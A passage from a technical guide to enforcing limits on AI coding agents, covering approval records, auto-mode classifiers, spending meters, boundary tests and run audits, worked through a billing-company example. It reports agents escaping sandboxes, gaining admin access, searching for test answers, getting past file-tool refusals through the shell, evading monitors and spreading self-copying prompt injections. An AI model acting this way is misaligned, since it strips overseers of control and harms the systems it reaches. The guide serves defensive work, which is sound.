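The attack tests used simulated tools, with a policy that declared which ones were reversible, so they tested Kairos's decisions but not the virtual machine's boundary. If that boundary and the monitor work, no action takes effect outside the virtual machine until Kairos releases it, whatever the agent does. Whether Kairos releases the right actions is less certain. In most of the AutoDojo attacks that still worked, the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the decision-maker treated instructions planted in it as authorized.

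### How often people catch a bad action

Human approval is the usual control for actions that can't be undone. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 percent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the actions were probably harmless. A controlled study for Anthropic gives stronger evidence of carelessness. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts of a coding session, and only 143 (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so developers whose own work is at risk might reject such commands more often.

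Requiring approval therefore ensures that someone clicked, but not that they considered the action. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, which suggests that people take more care over larger decisions. The billing company should ask for approval rarely, and show the developer what the action will do as well as its text.

### Binding an approval to one action

The approval automaton needed each approval to cover one exact statement, once. The service that carries out the change can enforce this with a record like the following:

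```
action:    fingerprint of the exact database statement
target:    production database, version 212
effects:   adds 1 column, deletes 0 rows
approver:  a named developer
expires:   in 30 minutes
uses left: 1
```

The fingerprint is a code computed from the statement, and in practice any edit to the statement changes it. If the agent submits a different statement, the fingerprints don't match and the service rejects it. The database version matters because the same statement can have different effects after the data changes, just as `make clean` can in different projects. If the approved statement runs a script, the fingerprint has to cover the script too.

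The service must check the record and use it up in a single step. Otherwise two sub-agents could both see "uses left: 1" and each run the statement.

### Auto mode as a substitute for approval

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model, rather than the user, decides whether the agent's actions can go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads and most edits inside the project skip this review. For other actions, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output, so neither can persuade it.

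The classifier caught about 83 percent of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorized. The sample had only 52 real cases, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the 17 percent miss rate is roughly 9 to 30 percent. The classifier also blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the branch's history.

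Anthropic's later results are better, although they come from different tests:

- Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. Of the 116 it allowed, the testers rejected only six, so a tired reviewer may add little protection.
- After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12 to 7 percent.
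- None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Anthropic's latest models averaged only 0.09 percent without it, so this test shows little about what auto mode adds.

Wu and colleagues' result of 62.7 percent is much worse, but they used tasks in which a classifier couldn't detect the harm by reading commands. They also used other companies' models for the agent and the classifier.

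After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user, or ends the run if no user is present. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions start in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production. The billing company can use auto mode for routine commands, but its rule on production changes requires a person's approval, so a classifier's approval isn't enough.

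### Limits on money, time and number of actions

A hard limit caps the total damage without any need to judge individual actions. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of containers. Auto mode's classifier stopped it, but a limit of ten per run would have prevented most of the damage even if the classifier had missed it.

The environment can cap an agent's running time, its number of actions per minute, and its total number of actions. A cap on actions should count effects rather than tool calls, since a single database statement can delete every invoice. A rate limit gives people time to notice a problem, though it doesn't lower the eventual total.

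The counter has to run outside the sandbox and cover the whole run. If each new sub-agent received its own $50, an agent could raise its budget by starting more of them.

Even a shared counter can fail when agents work in parallel. Suppose the meter allows a call whenever spending is below $50. If ten sub-agents each see $49 spent and each start a $2 call, the total reaches $49 + (10 × $2) = $69.

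Adding the price of the new call to the check isn't enough. With $47 spent, each of the ten agents would calculate a total of $49 and proceed, and the run would cost $67. This happens because other agents can act on the old total after one agent reads it and before that agent updates it. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the same problem with agents that share a booking.

The reservation described in the first section closes this gap if the meter checks the total and reserves the money in one step:

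```
reserve(max_cost):        # one step that nothing can interrupt
    if spent + reserved + max_cost >= 50:
        refuse
    reserved = reserved + max_cost

settle(max_cost, actual_cost):        # also one step
    reserved = reserved - max_cost
    spent = spent + actual_cost
```

With $49 spent, the meter blocks all ten calls, because each would bring the total to $51. With $47 spent, it allows the first call and reserves $2 for it, which brings the total to $49, then blocks the other nine. If the first call costs only $1.20, the meter frees the remaining 80 cents for a smaller call.

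As long as no call costs more than its reservation, `spent + reserved` stays below $50 no matter how many agents run or in what order they finish. The harness therefore has to cap the length of each model response, because length determines most of the cost. If an agent crashes during a call, the meter must keep the reservation until the actual cost is known.

This guarantee leaves some of the budget unused, because reservations can block calls that would have fit. That matters little for the billing agent, which can wait for an earlier call to settle and then try again.

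### "Change the production database only with a person's approval"

The billing company can combine staging and approval in the separate service that makes production changes:

1. The agent submits a statement, which is its only way to reach the production database.
2. The service runs the statement on an isolated, recent copy of the database and records the effects. The agent receives only a summary without customer data.
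3. A developer sees the statement and its effects, and approves or rejects that exact change.
4. The service checks the approval, marks it as used, and applies the statement inside a database transaction, which keeps the changes provisional until a commit.
5. If the effects match those the developer approved, the service commits. Otherwise it rolls the transaction back and asks for a new approval.

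The trial run can reveal damage that isn't obvious from the command's text. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, a database migration command would also have dropped three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

In some databases, changing a record triggers other actions, such as emailing a customer. The service has to turn these off in the trial run and hold them until the real change commits, because rolling back the transaction wouldn't recall an email.

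The company also needs backups, since a developer can approve a change that turns out a week later to be wrong. But restoring the whole database would erase a week of legitimate payments. Instead of deleting invoices immediately, the service can mark them as deleted and keep them for 30 days, so a developer can restore them without changing other data.

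## How enforced constraints fail and how to test them

The rule on production changes now depends on a separate service, a record of approvals, a copy of the database, and a network block that leaves the agent no other route. If any of these doesn't work as the company believes, the agent may be able to change the production database without approval. Many of these failures have ordinary causes, such as a forgotten route or a wrong setting, and the company can find them by attempting the forbidden action itself.

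### Checks that cover only one tool

As noted earlier, a path check in the file-editing tool gives little protection if the agent's shell can write to the same files.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, looked for this gap in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In some runs they replaced the model with a script that issued the product's own tool calls. This applies the adversary test, because the results show what the harness permits regardless of what a model would choose. In Gemini CLI's least restricted mode, called bypass, the file tool blocked writes outside the workspace, even through a symbolic link, but a shell command then wrote to the same place.

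When a real model was given the task five times, it wrote the forbidden file through the shell every time. In four of those runs, the file tool had first rejected the write. The model may not have been trying to evade the constraint, since a refusal can look like an ordinary error, and a persistent agent responds to errors by trying another tool.

Li and colleagues consider partial protection the most dangerous kind, because a check that still works in one tool can lead a developer to think the whole boundary is still there. A developer who chooses bypass mode, by contrast, should expect weak protection.

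Network access had the same gap. The built-in tools for fetching web pages in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which host they were contacting, but a shell command reached an internal host under all three products. The remedy is to put the check at a point every path must pass through, such as the kernel for files or the only route out of the sandbox for network traffic.

### Settings that are wrong, ignored or read too early

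A sandbox can isolate code correctly and still be open to the wrong people. During OpenAI's July incident, an agent ran code in sandboxes hosted by the cloud company Modal. Modal's chief technology officer, whom Willison quotes, said a customer had published an access point with no login, so anyone on the internet could use that customer's sandboxes. The isolation between the sandboxes and Modal's own systems held.

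A policy file can also be invalid without anyone noticing. In September 2026 GitHub released a validator for the settings that companies use to control Copilot, its coding assistant. According to *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a guide from the consultancy Convective, GitHub did this because malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". A harness that can't read a rule should refuse to start, because if it runs without the rule, a missing comma removes a constraint. A misspelled setting can be even harder to notice, because the file is still valid and the harness may skip a name it doesn't recognize.

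Sometimes the settings are correct but the harness acts on them in the wrong order. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer opened someone else's repository, whose project settings included a hook. Claude Code read the settings at startup and ran the hook before prompting the developer to confirm that they trusted the folder.

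Anthropic fixed all three by waiting for the user's consent before reading or running anything from the project's configuration. It advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration like a request from the internet.

### Flaws in trusted components

A service the sandbox is allowed to contact becomes part of the boundary, because the agent can send it any input. A flaw in how the service handles that input may let the agent escape the sandbox.

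ChatGPT runs small web applications in an isolated frame that can send messages to the main page. A mathematics component on the main page accepted messages without checking which frame had sent them. The company Parameter Labs combined this flaw with other weaknesses to reach users' private data, as Willison reported in October 2026. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

In May 2026 Anthropic concluded that custom components are usually the weakest. The hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp that it used had held, but its own custom proxy had let files out through an approved domain. Standard components may be less safe than this suggests, since the proxy that failed in OpenAI's July incident was Artifactory, a commercial product.

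In August the security company Trail of Bits tested whether GPT-5.6-Cyber could escape from a virtual machine. It concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent with strong hacking skills (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*). Trail of Bits blamed the amount of code open to attack, and noted that even a harmless feature like a display adds to it. A mature component is probably still a better choice than a new one, but the operator should remove every feature the agent doesn't need, such as the display in the billing agent's case.

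### Monitors that read what the agent writes

When a model decides whether an action may run, an adversary can also attack through that model's input. Li and colleagues examined the monitoring models in Claude Code's auto mode and in Codex. Both monitors read the text of the proposed action. Codex's monitor also read tool output and the agent's justification, and Codex stored the verdict in a file that the agent could write to.

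Li and colleagues didn't try to make either monitor approve a harmful action, so they identified the channel but didn't measure how easy it is to exploit. They did test what happens when a monitor breaks, by replaying five kinds of failure to each product, including empty replies and dropped connections. The products blocked the action in all ten cases, after one to three minutes of retries.

A monitor can also miss harm that isn't visible in the text it reads. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he says works 80 percent of the time, according to Willison. The command looked harmless but would load a file containing malicious code. In a few runs Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malicious process, but auto mode denied the command. Rehberger's figure covers only one attack, but it contrasts sharply with Anthropic's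 test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded. Because a monitor can block cleanup, it also makes sense to give a person or a separate program the power to stop the whole sandbox.

### Harm through permitted actions

An agent can do damage without bypassing any check, as in the approved-domain upload in Cowork. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, describes another case, in which an agent for a gym was restricted to certain functions of the booking system but not to certain customers. So it could change other people's reservations using only calls it was allowed to make.

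CoSAI distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource, which a sandbox controls, and what the agent may do there, which authorization has to control. It recommends tying every action to the person it is for, the resource it affects and the conditions under which it is allowed. If one agent delegates to another, the second should never have more authority than the first. In the products that Li and colleagues tested, sub-agents kept all of their parent's ability to write outside the workspace in all 45 runs. This doesn't give sub-agents more authority than their parent, but it also doesn't limit them to what their smaller task needs.

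Suppose the billing agent has a tool that corrects invoices on the payment provider's test account. A rule that allows the tool for "invoices" would let the agent alter any customer's invoice while fixing one. In terms of the earlier definition, the environment keeps the state inside *G*, but *G* is too wide, and stronger isolation can't correct that. The rule should allow the tool only for the invoice in the developer's request.

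### Agents compared with operating systems

Li and colleagues use their experiments to support a comparison between coding agents and operating systems, since agents now do many of the same jobs, such as starting processes, managing files, loading extensions and saving state. They argue that because an agent's outputs have all the authority of the user, those outputs run with little restriction, much like a kernel in "Ring 0", the processor mode with full privileges.

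The researchers took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each inside the agents.

| Verdict | Mechanisms | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | 11 | Works in essentially the same way | Reading files |
| Degraded | 26 | Exists, but protection depends on the model or on a check that another path avoids | A path check in the file tool only |
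| Missing | 65 | No counterpart found | A limit on each task's memory |
| Mutated | 14 | Exists, but works too differently for the usual reasoning to apply | Resuming a session restores its text but not its running state |

The paper also calls some problems "novel" because operating systems have nothing similar. One example is an agent using too many tokens, which wastes money as well as computing capacity.

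The 65 missing mechanisms aren't 65 vulnerabilities, because the comparison deliberately ignores any sandbox around the agent. A memory limit set by a container, for example, doesn't count. 84 of the 116 verdicts rest on the researchers' analysis of documentation and design, without an experiment or published measurement. The researchers tested 25 mechanisms in 13 experiments. The results matched the analysis for 16 mechanisms, added detail for seven, and changed the verdict from missing to degraded for two. They chose mechanisms that were safe and informative to test, so these proportions may not hold for the rest.

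Some of the other results bear on the gates and approvals described earlier:

- All three products accepted a forged record in a saved session as a message from the user. A gate therefore can't rely on the agent's transcript to show that someone approved an action.
- Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task while the process kept running. A gate that halts a run has to confirm that the processes have ended.
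- Agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. The service that applies production changes must use its own clock to decide whether an approval has expired.

Li and colleagues also audited common defenses to see whether they met Anderson's three requirements. Rules in the system prompt met none of them. Hooks, information-flow monitors and host sandboxes all met the first two, which are that the agent can't bypass the check or tamper with it.

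Two of these grades look generous. Hooks passed as tamper-proof, but in bypass mode all three agents could write to their own settings files, where products typically register their hooks. The experiment didn't test whether the products applied changes made to those files. Host sandboxes passed as verifiable because the paper's test is whether someone can check the policy in advance. Anderson required the mechanism itself to be small enough to verify, and a sandbox that relies on the Linux kernel doesn't meet that standard.

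### The 2026 incidents

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. It found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, according to its report, which Willison quotes. According to the prompts, the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner. The models found real systems and treated them as part of the exercise. One organization became a target because it shared a name with the fictional company in the test.

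The boundary was missing, so the models didn't break out of anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, says that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the environment's configuration. It had needed several layers, including explicit limits in the prompt, a process to verify that the sandbox was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene during a run.

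Extra layers help only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Here the prompt's statement about internet access and the configuration rested on the same assumption, so both were wrong when it was. Anthropic now advises developers to state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies when the sandbox is open. A false claim can also mislead the model about other things it sees, and Anthropic thinks this one may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real.

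The instruction depends on the model's compliance, so it only supplements the network block. Anthropic blames the models' behavior as well as the setup. Its preliminary findings are that the models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It planned an independent review with METR.

OpenAI's incident was different because its sandbox was meant to be sealed and the agents got out through an unknown vulnerability. According to OpenAI's account, summarized in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), agents in training and testing began looking for a way onto the internet around April. By late May they had found flaws in the package proxy, the only network service they were allowed to use, and had turned it into a message board. They later broke into Hugging Face to look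 for the answers to a test.

The incident lasted for weeks partly because of how OpenAI responded, though a previously unknown flaw is hard to defend against. In late May, an internal team saw an agent posting on the message board and did nothing. OpenAI acted in early July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the proxy, but it rebuilt the machine without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. By July 19, the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

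James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, said in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that both companies' explanations were plausible but hard to verify because the public doesn't know the details. METR has since tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of agents by trying to defeat it, and the newsletter *AI #192* summarized the result as "More work left to do".

### Whether sandboxing is enough

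Some security specialists see the OpenAI incident mainly as the result of a bad sandbox. Coder's chief executive argues in his TechRadar article that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome, though his company has a commercial interest in the subject. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek thinks an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped in a similar way with the right harness. In a comment that Willison quotes, he says the incident surprises only people who assume OpenAI's sandboxes are sound.

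Trail of Bits' result weakens this view, because many operators would consider a standard virtual machine a strong sandbox, though a stripped-down one with fewer features to attack might have held. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, say that the AI safety community has largely treated the incidents as a crisis of alignment, a failure to give models the right aims. They look for a position between that community and the security specialists.

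Green describes how malicious instructions could spread between agents even if every sandbox held. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but shared a package cache, where they left instructions that changed what other agents did. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green says this supplies both parts of a worm, a program that spreads by itself: text that takes over an agent, and an agent that passes the text on. Personal agents that belong to different people could spread such text through email, Slack or shared documents without leaving their sandboxes.

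Some evidence suggests that this could happen. According to Green, OpenAI researchers have shown that models will pass on prompt injections that copy themselves, although nobody has seen one spreading in the wild. Anthropic had a minor scare of this kind when staff posted the prompt from its phishing exercise in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic added a marker to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text.

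Green's argument shows that isolating each agent isn't enough when the agents share a channel. Constraints outside the model can still help, because an operator can restrict the channel too. The billing company should make its copy of approved packages read-only so that agents can't use it to leave messages. Email is harder to restrict because an email agent has to send messages. The receiving harness can label every incoming message as untrusted and limit what the agent does after reading it, but this makes the agent less useful, as provenance tracking usually does.

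### Testing the boundary from inside

Anthropic's network misconfiguration would have been easy to find by having a program inside the sandbox try to open a web page. Anthropic now asks testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Convective recommends scripting attempts at forbidden actions so that a team can repeat them after every change.

For the billing agent, a test could work as follows:

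1. Start a fresh session with the same account, settings and harness version as a real run, and confirm which policy the harness loaded.
2. Attempt each forbidden action from inside with a script. Use harmless targets, such as an empty marker file, a server the company owns and a dummy password.
3. Repeat the attempt through every path that might reach the same resource.
4. Attempt a similar permitted action, which should succeed. Otherwise a broken network could look like a working block.
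5. Check the result from outside the sandbox. Li and colleagues judged their experiments by the state of the container, not by what the tools reported, and counted an action as blocked only if they had confirmed the attempt.
6. Stop the proxy, the policy program and the approval service one at a time, and give each an invalid configuration. The harness should refuse the affected actions every time.

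If any test fails, the harness should not start the real run.

| Rule | Forbidden attempts | Paths to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Write only inside the repository | Create a marker file in the home folder | File tool, shell, hooks, local tool servers, sub-agents, symbolic links |
| Send no customer data outside | Send a made-up record to an unlisted server | Web tool, shell, package manager, name lookups, permitted services with another account's key |
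| Change production only with approval | Submit an unapproved statement, an edited one, and one whose approval is used up | The approval service, a direct database connection, scripts that run after a merge |
| Pass the tests without editing them | Change a test, a test setting, and the recorded result | File tool, shell, the submitted change |
| Spend less than $50 | Start several calls at once near the limit | Main agent, sub-agents, any key that can buy services |

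The production tests should run against a copy of the database, in case the block fails. The used-up approval is worth testing because NVIDIA warns that approving an action once and then letting it run repeatedly isn't adequate control. The readability rule isn't in the table because no program can recognize every violation.

The short tests can run before every session. The company should rerun the full set after any change to the harness, tools, policy or operating system, because an update can stop a rule from working without anyone noticing. It also has to test everywhere the agent runs. The local sandbox in GitHub's Copilot app correctly fails with an error when it can't apply its limits, but it doesn't cover cloud sessions or remote computers, as Convective points out.

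A script tests only the paths someone thought of. To find others, Anthropic advises having the model study the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. The test should run without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and the model should be told to stop and report if it escapes. Anthropic also advises checking that each test task can be solved, because agents often look for unintended routes when a task is impossible.

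### What a run of good behavior can show

Another way to test an agent is to give it ordinary work many times and count violations. By the earlier formula, an agent that breaks a rule with probability *p* in each independent run has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of *n* clean runs. The highest *p* that is still consistent with a clean record at 95 percent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

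(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*np*), so *np* ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 clean runs, the violation rate could therefore still be about 1 percent. Lowering that bound to 0.1 percent takes 3,000 clean runs. The approximation is poor for very small samples, which leave even more uncertainty. Li and colleagues note that when something happens in five runs out of five, the 95 percent interval for its true rate extends down to 57 percent, so they report only that they saw no exception in five runs.

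The bound also applies only to the model and the kind of work in the sample. When Li and colleagues had another program edit a file while the agent was working on it, the agent kept the other program's change in all 99 valid runs, usually because the model reread the file. The scripted tests showed that most of the tools would have overwritten the change. In the network experiment, the model never tried to reach the internal host from Claude Code, although the shell would have let it.

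Sampling can easily miss a serious problem. Anthropic's six runs were out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If violations were spread evenly, a sample of 300 runs would have had only about a 1.3 percent chance of including one. A single connection attempt from inside the misconfigured environment would have shown that it was open.

A boundary test can take few attempts because an enforced constraint doesn't depend on the model's behavior. If the kernel blocks a write once, it will block the same write from any model, as long as the configuration stays the same. Repeating the attempt 300 times adds little unless timing matters, such as when several agents share a budget. The remaining uncertainty is about untried paths and undiscovered flaws, and the 3/*n* bound doesn't apply to either.

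### Auditing the whole run

An agent's final answer may not reveal what it did along the way. For example, it could produce a correct invoice report after opening files it had no permission to read. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit to find such violations. It records every tool call, data access and message between agents in logs that the agents can't alter, then compares the logs with the rules after the run.

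Liu and colleagues' benchmark has 210 tasks in eight areas, including finance, healthcare and software engineering. The requests are harmless, but each task includes tools the agent shouldn't use and records that look relevant but are out of scope. They tested ten combinations of model and harness, mostly with teams of agents. They scored task completion and rule adherence from 0 to 1, deducting more for more serious violations.

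| Model | Harness | Task completion | Adherence, all rules | Adherence, data access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenClaw | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenClaw | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Configurations that completed more of the work tended to follow the rules less, and violations increased with the number of actions. Data access was the weakest area in all ten combinations. The agents usually chose a reasonable tool but used it on the wrong record, much like the gym's booking agent.

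Moving Claude Opus 4.6 from the OpenClaw harness to Claude Code improved both completion and adherence. Moving GPT-5.4 to Codex improved completion but reduced adherence. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger number of actions GPT-5.4 took in Codex.

Teams of agents did worse than single agents, with adherence falling from 0.91 to 0.64 for tools and from 0.85 to 0.63 for data access. When agents broke the rules on sharing information, they usually sent too much to a permitted recipient rather than contacting a forbidden one.

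The paper's text gives the best overall score as 0.32, but its results table gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.41. The agents didn't see the rules used to judge them, so some violations may reflect missing information, as in Wu and Gong's study. Because HarnessAudit checks the rules only after a run ends, its scores mainly show what agents do when the environment doesn't block forbidden actions.

The billing company could use the same method on real runs. If the logs show the agent reading a customer table that its task didn't require, the company has found a permission to remove, even if the agent's final work was correct. The company has to store the logs where the agent can't change them, because Claude Code and Codex could both rewrite their own transcripts in bypass mode.
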